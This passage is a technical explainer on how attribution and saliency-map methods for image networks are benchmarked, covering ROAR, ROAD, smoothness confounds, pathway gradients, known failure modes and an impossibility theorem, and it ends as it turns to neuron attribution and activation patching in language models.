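Suppose x2 is always a copy of x1 and the network uses only x1. The correct map is (1, 0). When ROAR removes x1 and trains a new network, that network learns to use x2 instead. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct map gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues, who designed ROAR, recognised that redundant features could cause problems but had not seen this happen in practice.

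A correct explanation of a poor network can also score badly on ROAR. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two independent coin tosses, where the label is the result of the first. One set of maps correctly marks the toss the model relies on, which is sometimes the useless second one. Removing the second toss leaves the first in the data, so a retrained model can still predict the label. Maps that always mark the first toss, regardless of the model, therefore get a better ROAR score.

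### The 2021 results

The table gives the areas under the curve that Khakzar and colleagues reported in 2021. Lower is better in every column. InputMCT is gradient times input, and InputIntGrad is ordinary integrated gradients. NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad are pathway gradients, each named after the score used to select the neurons.

| Method | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, Birdsnap | LeRF, CIFAR-10 | LeRF, Birdsnap | LeRF, ImageNet |
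|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.046 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.702 | 0.243 | 0.028 | 0.085 | 0.044 |
| InputMCT | 0.723 | 0.242 | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.043 |
| InputIntGrad | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.041 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| NeuronMCT | 0.580 | 0.117 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| NeuronIntGrad | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
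| NeuronIntGrad, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

Scoring neurons works better than applying the same formula to pixels. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels changed the output about four times as much with InputIntGrad as with NeuronIntGrad on ImageNet, and nine times as much on Birdsnap. NeuronIntGrad also did much better on ROAR on both datasets.

The "Input" and "Neuron" rows aren't quite comparable, because the input versions multiply each gradient by the pixel's value and the pathway gradient doesn't. The first row is a cleaner control for neuron selection, since a pathway gradient with no neurons frozen is just the plain gradient. Compared with that row, selecting neurons with NeuronIntGrad lowers the ROAR area from 0.728 to 0.574 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.269 to 0.099 on Birdsnap. Neither method multiplies by the pixel's value, so leaving out the multiplication doesn't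 explain the improvement.

The neuron methods and Grad-CAM score roughly the same. The unsmoothed neuron methods are slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and slightly behind on ImageNet. On Birdsnap, they are ahead in LeRF and behind in ROAR. Most of these differences are 0.01 or less, and Khakzar and colleagues give no margins of error for the areas. The smoothed version of NeuronIntGrad has the lowest ROAR score on both datasets tested with ROAR, but it only equals Grad-CAM in LeRF on ImageNet.

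The pathway gradient's advantage over Grad-CAM is mainly its detail. The benchmarks don't reward this directly, and ROAR may even penalize it.

### How much does smoothness explain?

Khakzar and colleagues smoothed the map with a morphological opening, an image filter that deletes bright specks and keeps larger bright patches. The filter uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. But it lowered the ROAR area on CIFAR-10 by 0.05, almost a third of the gap between InputIntGrad and NeuronIntGrad. On Birdsnap it lowered the area by only 0.009, about 6% of the gap.

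Khakzar and colleagues' 2019 results are consistent with this. PruneGrad-Mid, which stops the backward pass at a hidden layer, produces smoother and less detailed maps than PruneGrad, yet it beat Grad-CAM in ROAR and PruneGrad did not. They suggest that a grainy map leaves parts of the object visible between the removed pixels, so the retrained network can still learn from them, while a smooth map covers the object completely. Stopping at a different layer also changes what the map shows, so smoothness may not explain the whole difference.

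Song and colleagues isolated the effect of the removed region's shape by using no attribution method at all. On the CUB bird photographs, they removed either randomly chosen pixels or one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area, and then retrained the network:

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
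| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither choice contains information about the network, but the rectangle has much better ROAR scores because a network can predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large missing region.

Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps in two ways and tested them on three datasets. One filter improved the average ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76. Only Grad-CAM showed no consistent improvement, since its maps are already smooth. They also measured the roughness of unblurred maps by their total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed, roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

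The correlation can't show that smoothness explains 82% to 95% of the pathway gradient's advantage, because a less noisy map is both smoother and, often, more accurate. Blurring can also bring out information that a map already contains, because important pixels tend to lie close together and averaging neighbouring scores removes some random error. But the random rectangles show that ROAR would give better scores to smooth shapes even if the maps contained nothing useful.

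Khakzar and colleagues smoothed only NeuronIntGrad. A direct test of whether smoothing explains its advantage would be to apply the same opening filter to the plain gradient and InputIntGrad. If their scores approached NeuronIntGrad's, most of the benefit of selecting neurons would come from cleaner maps. However, the unsmoothed pathway gradient scores about the same as Grad-CAM in ROAR despite its grainier maps, which favours their method because smoothness alone can't easily explain it.

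### Information in the shape of the removed region

Smooth maps have an advantage in ROAR, and detailed ones can be at a disadvantage. If the removed pixels form the outline of a bird, the retrained network may recognise the bird from the shape of the gap. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example, in which a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map removes the object, but the position of the gap still shows which side it was on. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the good map gets a bad score.

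They describe the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the pattern of removed pixels and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which the benchmark is meant to measure. The second is what the pattern reveals about the class, and the third is what the pattern would still add once the altered image is known. If all the removed pixels are set to the same colour, the pattern is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and nothing cancels the second.

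Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the patterns from CIFAR-10 images, drawn in black and white, to test how much the patterns reveal. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with the patterns from one variant of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

The pattern of removed pixels may reveal the class, which could affect the 2021 results. Khakzar and colleagues filled removed pixels with a constant in 2019 and mention no other filling in 2021. Maps from integrated gradients often resemble the image, partly because the method multiplies by pixel values, so InputIntGrad's high ROAR area may come partly from such patterns. Pathway gradient maps are also detailed and may have the same problem, while Grad-CAM's blobs probably reveal less. It is unclear whether a fairer test would widen or narrow the gap between neuron-based and pixel-based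 methods.

Rong and colleagues propose ROAD ("remove and debias"), the measure that Mehrotra and colleagues used to test H-Sets. To make removed pixels hard to spot, ROAD replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

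The new filling changed the rankings. With constant filling and retraining, the variant of integrated gradients that averages over noisy copies of the image was the worst of four when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and the best when the least relevant were removed first. With the new filling, it was the best in both orders. Across eight methods, the correlation between the rankings from the two orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

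Retraining also made little difference to the rankings once the filled-in pixels were less conspicuous, so ROAD omits it. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

But ROAD doesn't remove the advantage of smooth maps. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, one of the two blurring filters improved the ROAD score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the other in 78, about as often as in ROAR. They advise researchers to report each map's roughness next to its score, but don't recommend giving up either benchmark.

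Coarse maps have the opposite problem in the randomization test. Enlarging a small grid makes neighbouring pixels similar in every map, so the maps look alike before and after randomization. Khakzar and colleagues found this with Grad-CAM and PruneGrad-Mid in 2019, and in 2021 they called the test unfair to Grad-CAM. The same lack of detail can therefore raise a method's score on one benchmark and lower it on another, regardless of how well the method explains the network.

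### None of the tests measures interactions

The randomization test compares a method's maps with each other. LeRF and ROAR use a map only to decide the order in which to remove pixels. None of these tests measures whether a method detects interactions between pixels. For example, the small network and the additive network q have the same map, (2, 2, 0), and therefore the same order of removal.

The effect of removing many pixels at once depends on their joint effects, so a method that finds whole objects may score higher. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that neuron-guided methods score better because neurons account for correlated pixels. Their results are compatible with this, but also with the simpler explanation that freezing low-scoring neurons removes noise from the gradient.

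Katakam's experiments with four-pixel shapes show how far removal scores and interactions can diverge. Katakam also ran a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first without retraining, so a low score is good:

| Task | Map | Overlap with the four pixels (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | Random | 0.060 | 0.547 |
| Multiplicative | Plain gradient | 0.090 | 0.462 |
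| Multiplicative | Integrated gradients | 0.048 | 0.460 |
| XOR | Random | −0.008 | 0.550 |
| XOR | Plain gradient | −0.038 | 0.474 |
| XOR | Integrated gradients | −0.142 | 0.459 |

In the multiplicative task, the four pixels multiply the background instead of adding to it. Integrated gradients had the worst overlap in both cases, worse than random scores, but its deletion scores were among the better ones. This may be because the networks, which were 80% to 94% accurate, also responded to some background pixels. Even so, a good deletion score doesn't mean that a map highlights the pixels that interact.

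### Evaluation in 2026

Researchers still remove pixels to test attribution maps, now mostly on vision transformers. *DAVE* (2026), for example, removes them from least to most important, as LeRF does, and tracks the probability of the class. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) sets the 196 patches of an image to zero one at a time in both orders, and defines faithfulness as

area with least important first − area with most important first.

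On ImageNet, the paper's own method had a combined score of 0.382 (0.548 − 0.165, with a 0.001 difference due to rounding), and the closest competitor had 0.369 (0.530 − 0.161). The competitor was slightly better at finding the most important patches, even though its combined score was lower.

Most evaluations add other tests, such as localization (how much of the map falls on the labelled object) and robustness (how little the map changes when the image changes slightly). Khakzar and colleagues avoided localization because a network may rely on something outside the object, in which case a correct map would score poorly.

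*Playing the Network Backward* is a careful example of current practice. It tests methods on an image transformer, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 565 test images with pixel-accurate outlines of the objects. It tries 2,021 settings, including settings for the competing methods, on a separate set of 50 images, and corrects its significance tests for the number of comparisons. The benchmark results from 2021 lack such checks.

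No method scores best on every measure. On the transformer, the best new variant placed 71% of its attribution on the object, compared with 64% for the best existing method. But AttnLRP, an existing LRP method for transformers, did better when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. The new variant's maps were also more than four times as sensitive to small changes in the image as those of the untuned version.

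Localization tests can also favor coarse maps. KernelSHAP, which gives one score to each of 80 regions, came first in the pointing game, where a method succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. All the pixels in KernelSHAP's top region tie for the highest score, so it succeeded if any of them lay on the object. It lost its lead when the paper instead used one pixel drawn at random from that region.

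Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, found a similar problem with bounding boxes, the rectangles that many datasets use to mark objects. They tested 13 methods on eight networks, from convolutional networks to several kinds of vision transformer. Grad-CAM and a close relative scored highest on localization with boxes on most of the networks, but tests with exact outlines showed that this was largely because the box test is too easy to pass.

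Nishankar and colleagues' main finding is that method rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers. *HiLRP* (2026), which covers 14 methods and 10 architectures, reports that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer. Both studies also tested faithfulness correlation, which compares the attribution scores of removed pixels with the change in the model's output. Nishankar and colleagues found that this metric barely separated the methods, and *HiLRP* reports that its values were indistinguishable from noise.

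The pathway gradient's results therefore apply to the ResNets on which Khakzar and colleagues measured them, and no one else appears to have tested the method independently. It isn't among the 14 methods that Gevaert and colleagues evaluated, the 13 that Nishankar and colleagues evaluated, or those in the main comparison of *Playing the Network Backward*. Song and colleagues cite the 2021 paper only as an example of research that uses ROAR.

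A new test on convolutional networks could use ROAD, smooth every method's maps in the same way, and include a pathway of randomly chosen active neurons to check whether the choice of neurons matters. The method would need changes before it could be tested on a vision transformer. A transformer's neurons usually have smooth activation functions and rarely output exactly zero, so zero is a less obvious baseline for them. Researchers would also have to decide how the gradient should pass through the attention layers.

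## Known failures of saliency maps

Benchmark scores are averages over many images, so a method with a good score can still make the same kind of error repeatedly. Researchers have traced several such errors to their causes. None of the experiments below tested the pathway gradient, so the main evidence on whether selecting neurons avoids an error comes from that method's formulas.

### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

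Guided backpropagation produces clear pictures that hardly depend on the class. To explain this, *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) starts with an untrained network whose weights are random. Each hidden neuron applies a filter w to a small patch y of the image and reaches the output through a weight v. Guided backpropagation sums v·w over the neurons with w·y > 0 and v > 0, placing each filter at the position of its patch.

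A filter is active only if it points roughly the same way as the image patch y. For every active filter that leans to one side of y, a mirror-image filter that leans equally far to the other side is just as likely. With enough filters, the sideways parts cancel and the average points along y. The method therefore redraws the image patch by patch. The class affects only the weights v, and the method discards the negative ones, so every class gets nearly the same picture.

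The plain gradient keeps the negative weights, which are as common as the positive ones in a random network. The copies of each patch therefore cancel and leave only noise, which is a reasonable map for an untrained network.

The reconstruction depends on each filter covering only a small patch of the image, because larger patches need many more filters before the orthogonal components cancel. A random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels produced a recognisable cat, while a random network with 4,096 hidden neurons, each connected to the whole photograph, produced noise.

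In a trained network, guided backpropagation reconstructs only part of the input image. Filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so patches without edges activate few neurons and are missing from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more of the background. In VGG-16, the map looked almost the same whether the final fully connected layers had trained or random weights, although those layers determine the class. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

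Whether selecting neurons avoids this problem depends on how the score treats signs. NeuronMCT discards the sign, so in the random network it selects about as many neurons with negative v as with positive v, and the copies cancel as they do for the gradient. NeuronIntGrad keeps the sign, so a sparse pathway contains only active neurons with positive v. If it contained all of them, the pathway gradient would equal guided backpropagation. The top-scoring neurons still have filters that match their patches, so keeping only those would produce a map that reproduces the image, with the high-contrast parts strongest.

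That argument applies to networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks the two methods differ, because guided backpropagation checks the sign of an already altered signal at every layer, while NeuronIntGrad scores neurons with the true gradient. The pathway gradient also passed the parameter randomization test on ResNet-50, which suggests that reconstruction doesn't dominate its maps for that network. Computing NeuronIntGrad maps for an untrained network would be a more direct check.

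### Rules that pass only positive contributions

Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that discard negative signals. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) treats it, LRP, Deep Taylor and RectGrad as versions of one "Negative Filtering Rule". In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) used a theorem about matrices to explain why discarding negative contributions in LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 produces maps that barely depend on the output.

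Passing relevance back through one layer amounts to multiplying by a matrix Z. Each column of Z belongs to one neuron in the later layer and lists the shares of its relevance that go to the neurons in the earlier layer. Under this rule no share is negative. Passing relevance through n layers multiplies by

C = Z₁·Z₂· … ·Zₙ.

Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron of the layer before and 30% to the second, and the second sends 40% and 60%. Two outputs that start from different neurons become harder to tell apart with each layer:

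| Layers passed | Starting from the first neuron | Starting from the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

The gap between the two shrinks to 30% of its size at every layer, and after ten layers it is about 0.000006. The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix combines those columns with non-negative weights, so the result stays inside the cone, and the cone narrows with each layer.

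Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of the matrices Z converges to a rank-1 matrix, C = c·γᵀ, if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are perpendicular. For any starting relevance v, Cv = c·(γᵀv), which is always the same vector c multiplied by a single number. The output can change only the overall scale or sign of the map, and most programs rescale the map before displaying it.

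Negative entries can prevent this. For example, the matrix with columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1) rotates every vector by 45 degrees and stretches it, so two perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular after any number of layers.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, and convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones because they mix only nearby positions. Sixt and colleagues tested convergence in practice by starting the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and measuring the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, most of the methods that alter the backward pass reached at least 0.99. The exceptions were the epsilon rule, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, LRP with α = 5 and β = 4, which converged more weakly. The common LRP setting of α = 2 and β = 1 converged even though it passes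 some negative relevance.

DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because positive and negative relevance can turn into each other as they pass through its layers. When the researchers removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. A popular mixture of LRP rules uses the epsilon rule for the final fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule for the rest. On VGG-16, changing the final layers mainly brightened or dimmed whole areas of this mixture's maps and left the fine detail the same.

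How much it matters that a saliency map ignores the later layers depends on the task. Sixt and colleagues accept that such a map may be adequate for finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, because local features are enough and nothing in the scan points to a competing class. Binder and colleagues found that LRP accurately predicted the effect of covering image patches. This is compatible with Sixt and colleagues' view, because most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, and a map that highlights it can do well without depending on the class.

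Selecting neurons doesn't cause this kind of convergence, because the pathway gradient's backward pass is an ordinary gradient through fewer neurons and keeps the negative weights. A pathway with only one neuron in some layer would also produce a rank-1 matrix, since every route would pass through that neuron, but explaining a different output would usually select a different neuron.

### Credit for a feature that has no effect

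In an ordinary photograph, nobody knows for certain which pixels a network ignores. Ashkan Khakzar, the lead author of the pathway gradient paper, and other researchers avoided this problem by creating images in which they controlled the answer. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, started with an image of random noise and optimised two small patches on it while the network's weights stayed fixed. They optimised patch A to activate class a, and patch N to activate a different class b without affecting class a. To achieve this, the loss for N included the penalty

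(Φₐ(A, N) − Φₐ(A))² + (Φₐ(N) − Φₐ(noise))²,

where Φₐ is the output for class a with the listed patches present. The first term penalises any effect of N when A is present, and the second any effect when A is absent. A map for class a should therefore give N no credit.

They generated 1,000 such images. They also ran two tests of whether maps change with the class. In the first, the image has one patch for each of two classes, and the score is the overlap between the two classes' maps, from 0 for none to 1 for identical maps. In the second, the image has a single patch that affects only one of the classes, and the score is the correlation between the credit it receives in the two maps. Lower is better in every column:

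| Method | Credit for the irrelevant patch | Two patches, overlap | One patch, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.931 | 0.951 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 |

Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region of the image that preserves the output. It gave the irrelevant patch the least credit, but when either of two patches was enough to produce the output, it tended to highlight only one. It also highlighted a lone patch for both classes, and only Grad-CAM clearly avoided that error.

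The first column is more reliable as a ranking than as exact shares of credit. The printed formula contains an error, and DeepSHAP, another method in the test, scored 1.03. A share of a total can exceed 1 only if some of the scores are negative.

A high gradient score can also be correct, because the patch has no effect as a whole but its pixels can still have effects that cancel. For example, x1 − x2 has slopes of 1 and −1 at (1, 1), but removing both features leaves the output at 0. The experiment shows that a gradient map doesn't reveal which patches matter as a whole, which is what people usually want to know.

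Khakzar and colleagues describe the pathway gradient in their review of earlier work but left it out of the experiment. Either result is plausible. Patch N activates neurons for class b, and if those neurons contribute little to class a, the method freezes them and the patch fades from the map. But the optimisation may have found a patch whose effects on class a cancel out. Freezing only some of the neurons involved could then give N undeserved credit, as in the earlier example of the ear and the wheel.

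GradCAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that also works in earlier layers, had a score of 0.453 for the irrelevant patch in the last block of a ResNet, but between 0.815 and 0.906 in the three earlier blocks. The pathway gradient continues through all of these layers to the pixels, so choosing the right late neurons may not be enough to keep the patch out of the map.

### Noise, small changes and shifted inputs

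Gradient maps of deep networks are grainy because the gradient can differ greatly between neighboring pixels. The gradient is exact, but the grain becomes a problem when someone treats the gradient as a measure of a pixel's importance. Freezing low-scoring neurons probably removes some of the grain, which would fit the benchmark results.

The gradient can also jump when a neuron switches on, as h1 does in the small network. With x2 = 0.5 and x3 = 1, raising x1 from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the gradient from (0, 0, 0.2) to (2, 2, 0.2), although the output rises only from 0.2 to 0.22. An attacker can search for a tiny change to a photograph that switches many neurons on or off. Sarpong and Commey report that such manipulation can produce arbitrary saliency maps while the prediction hardly changes.

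Selection prevents the jump in this example. The neuron h1 has only just switched on, so its activation is 0.01 and its score is 0.02, well below h2's score of 0.2. A pathway of one neuron keeps h2 in both cases, and the map stays at (0, 0, 0.2). More generally, a neuron near its switching point has a small activation and is likely to fall below the threshold. However, selection causes the instability described earlier, in which the whole map changes when one neuron overtakes another in the ranking.

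Someone who can edit the network can also mislead users. Sixt and colleagues cite researchers who altered Grad-CAM's maps arbitrarily by slightly changing a model's architecture. The pathway gradient is open to the same kind of attack. Suppose someone adds two copies of ReLU(x3) to the small network, with output weights of 5 and −5. The copies cancel on every input, so the function and its plain gradient don't change, but the pathway gradient can change because it depends on which neurons are selected. At (1, 1, 1), NeuronIntGrad gives the copies scores of 5 and −5, and a pathway of two neurons contains the first copy and h1. The map becomes (2, 2, 5), which ranks x3 first although x3 contributes only 0.2. NeuronMCT ignores the sign and selects both copies, which cancel and leave a blank map.

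A map can even change when neither the image nor the predictions do. Barez and colleagues list sensitivity to input transformations that have no effect on the model among the reasons for doubting attribution methods. Suppose a program stores x1 with 1 added to it, and the network compensates by changing the bias of h1 from −1 to −2. The input (1, 1, 1) becomes (2, 1, 1) and every output stays the same. The maps of several methods do not:

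| Method | Original encoding | x1 stored with 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 2, 0.2) | (2, 2, 0.2) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 2, 0.2) | (4, 2, 0.2) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (1, 1, 0.2) | (1.33, 0.67, 0.2) |
| Pathway gradient, one neuron | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |

Integrated gradients would give its original scores if the user also moved the baseline to (1, 0, 0), but a user who always uses a zero baseline would not notice that this was necessary. The pathway gradient avoids the problem because the shift doesn't change any neuron's activation or slope.

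Changing an input's units can change its gradient without changing the network's output. If the program stores x1 multiplied by 10 and the network's weight for x1 is divided by 10, the slope for x1 falls from 2 to 0.2 in both the plain and the pathway gradient. Gradient times input and integrated gradients don't change, because the larger value makes up for the smaller slope.

Methods often disagree because so many choices affect the scores. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that "which explanation is correct?" is usually a poorly posed question because each explanation depends on different mathematical assumptions, and they propose reporting those assumptions with every map. Differing assumptions account for disagreement between methods better than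 they justify changes in a map caused by manipulating the input or network.

### Prominent features instead of informative ones

Attribution maps became popular partly because they seemed to expose shortcuts. In a well-known case, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the classifier had learned to rely on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a highlighted watermark is good evidence of a shortcut.

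The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three training sets. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark in a fixed position. In the balanced set, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. The third set had no watermarks. Twenty-five convolutional networks were trained on each set, using five splits of the data and five random starting points.

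The confounded networks did learn the shortcut. Their AUROC (the chance that a network rates a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat one) was 0.92 on confounded test images and 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both.

The researchers then computed maps for the same test images with and without the watermark, and divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, whichever training set the network had learned from. The table gives the share of the variation in this ratio explained by the watermark's presence in the test image and by its role in training:

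| Method | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 54% | 3% |
| Edge filter | 39% | 0% |
| Pixel values | 51% | 0% |

Deconvolution is a relative of guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP is a variant of integrated gradients. The last two rows use only the image, not the network, yet they react to the watermark much as the attribution methods do.

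Part of the effect comes from the watermark making its area brighter. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks trained on an inverted encoding, in which larger numbers meant darker pixels. With this encoding, the watermark lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, and for integrated gradients in the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermark extra attribution, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

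A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Brighter test images gave the lightness channel a larger share of the attribution for every method except deconvolution, whether or not lightness had been informative in training.

These results seriously weaken the inference from "the map highlights the watermark" to "the network learned a shortcut", but they don't show that the attributions were all wrong. A network trained on balanced data may use the watermarked pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it, so its output would depend on them. Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the highest attribution, and it did affect them somewhat, as their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones. The researchers used absolute values, which hide whether the watermark counted for or against a class, and they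 tested only one type of convolutional network with default settings. They accept that informativeness and novelty may also have some influence.

The study's five methods don't include the plain gradient or any method that selects neurons. The pathway gradient doesn't multiply by pixel values, so it avoids the most direct effect of brightness. But its neuron scores include activations, and a prominent watermark strongly activates the neurons that detect it. If the output depends on those neurons even slightly, they could displace neurons that respond to the animal. The confounded and balanced networks would make a good test, because if the pathway gradient detects shortcuts, it should give the watermark clearly more attribution in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones.

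### The impossibility theorem

All these failures concern particular methods or networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), covers every linear method that satisfies completeness. A method is linear in this sense if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The baseline may be a single input or an average over many.

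Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem is about using their scores to answer a question about one feature near the input, such as whether raising it would raise or lower the output. It assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of values the question is about, and that the possible models include those that behave as required inside that range and are piecewise linear with only a few pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

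Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a rule sorts models into "rising" and "falling", its worst-case chances of recognising each type add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

The proof builds two models that differ in exactly the way the question asks about but have the same score. Take one feature with the value 1, a baseline of 0, and a question about the range from 0.9 to 1.1:

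- Model A falls in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.9, and then rises as f(x) = x.
- Model B rises in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, and then falls as f(x) = 2 − x.

Models A and B both output 1 at the input and 1 at the baseline, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 0. Yet raising the feature raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Similar models can be built for any other score. For example, if the first line of model A starts at −4 instead of 1, the score becomes 5, but nothing changes near the input. The same models work with more features if their outputs don't depend on the added ones, because linearity ensures that the score stays the same.

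The gradient distinguishes A from B because their slopes at the input are 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always answers such questions correctly if the range is small enough. Srinivas and Fleuret had already proved that complete maps cannot depend only on the function's behaviour around the input. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that maps that are both complete and linear may contain no usable information about that behaviour.

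A worst case needn't be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attribution methods could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if changing it would affect the output much. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in nearly every case. The gradient and two other local methods were sometimes much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test used single pixels, which rarely matter much by themselves, so it is weak evidence about maps that people read by region.

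One defence is that integrated gradients is meant to divide up the change from the baseline, and a score of 0 is correct for that purpose in both A and B. But people also use the scores to answer questions about nearby changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trials study that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that removing an eligibility rule would not affect the results.

The theorem doesn't cover the pathway gradient, which is neither complete, as explained earlier, nor linear. For example, at x1 = x3 = 1, a one-neuron pathway gives x3 a score of 0 in 2·ReLU(x1) + 0.2·ReLU(x3), but a score of 0.2 in 0.2·ReLU(x3) alone.

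The theorem does not apply to the pathway gradient, but this is not evidence that the method works, because the theorem does not apply to the plain gradient either, and the plain gradient did no better than guessing on images. The pathway gradient also lacks the plain gradient's guarantee for small changes. In the small network, it gives x3 a score of 0 although the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of x3.

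### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question precisely and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, a user can try random values in that range and see whether the output changes. If L is the steepest possible slope, δ the width of the range and ε the smallest change worth detecting, they give the chance of detecting such a change with n runs as

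1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five runs give a chance of 92%. The method gives no false positives, because a feature without influence leaves every output the same. But examining ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

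The four-term interaction test is also a direct query, and it needs only four runs for a pair of features. But a user has to know which features to test, and an image has far too many pixels and groups of pixels to try them all. The strongest remaining argument for saliency maps is that one or two backward passes can narrow this search. Barez and colleagues note that attribution can locate prominent input features and that removing them can then test whether they have a causal role. In the cat and dog networks, a map that highlights the watermark gives the user a feature to test, though it doesn't establish a shortcut. The user can then add the watermark to clean photographs of both animals and check whether the networks become more likely to answer "dog".

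## Neuron attribution in language models

Users of a saliency map can check a highlighted feature by changing it and running the model again. Researchers studying language models have made this check part of their method. They score a model's internal units for a given input, keep the highest-scoring ones, and alter them to see whether the output changes as expected from the scores. The result is usually a circuit, a small set of internal units that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task, rather than a map of the input.

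A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens. They alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. In this section, "neurons" are the hidden units of the MLP layers.

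### Patching

Activation patching is the most direct way to measure a unit's effect. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The parents" and "The parent". They copy one unit's activation from the second run into the first and record the change in the output. This change is the unit's marginal contribution, with its activation on the second prompt as the baseline.

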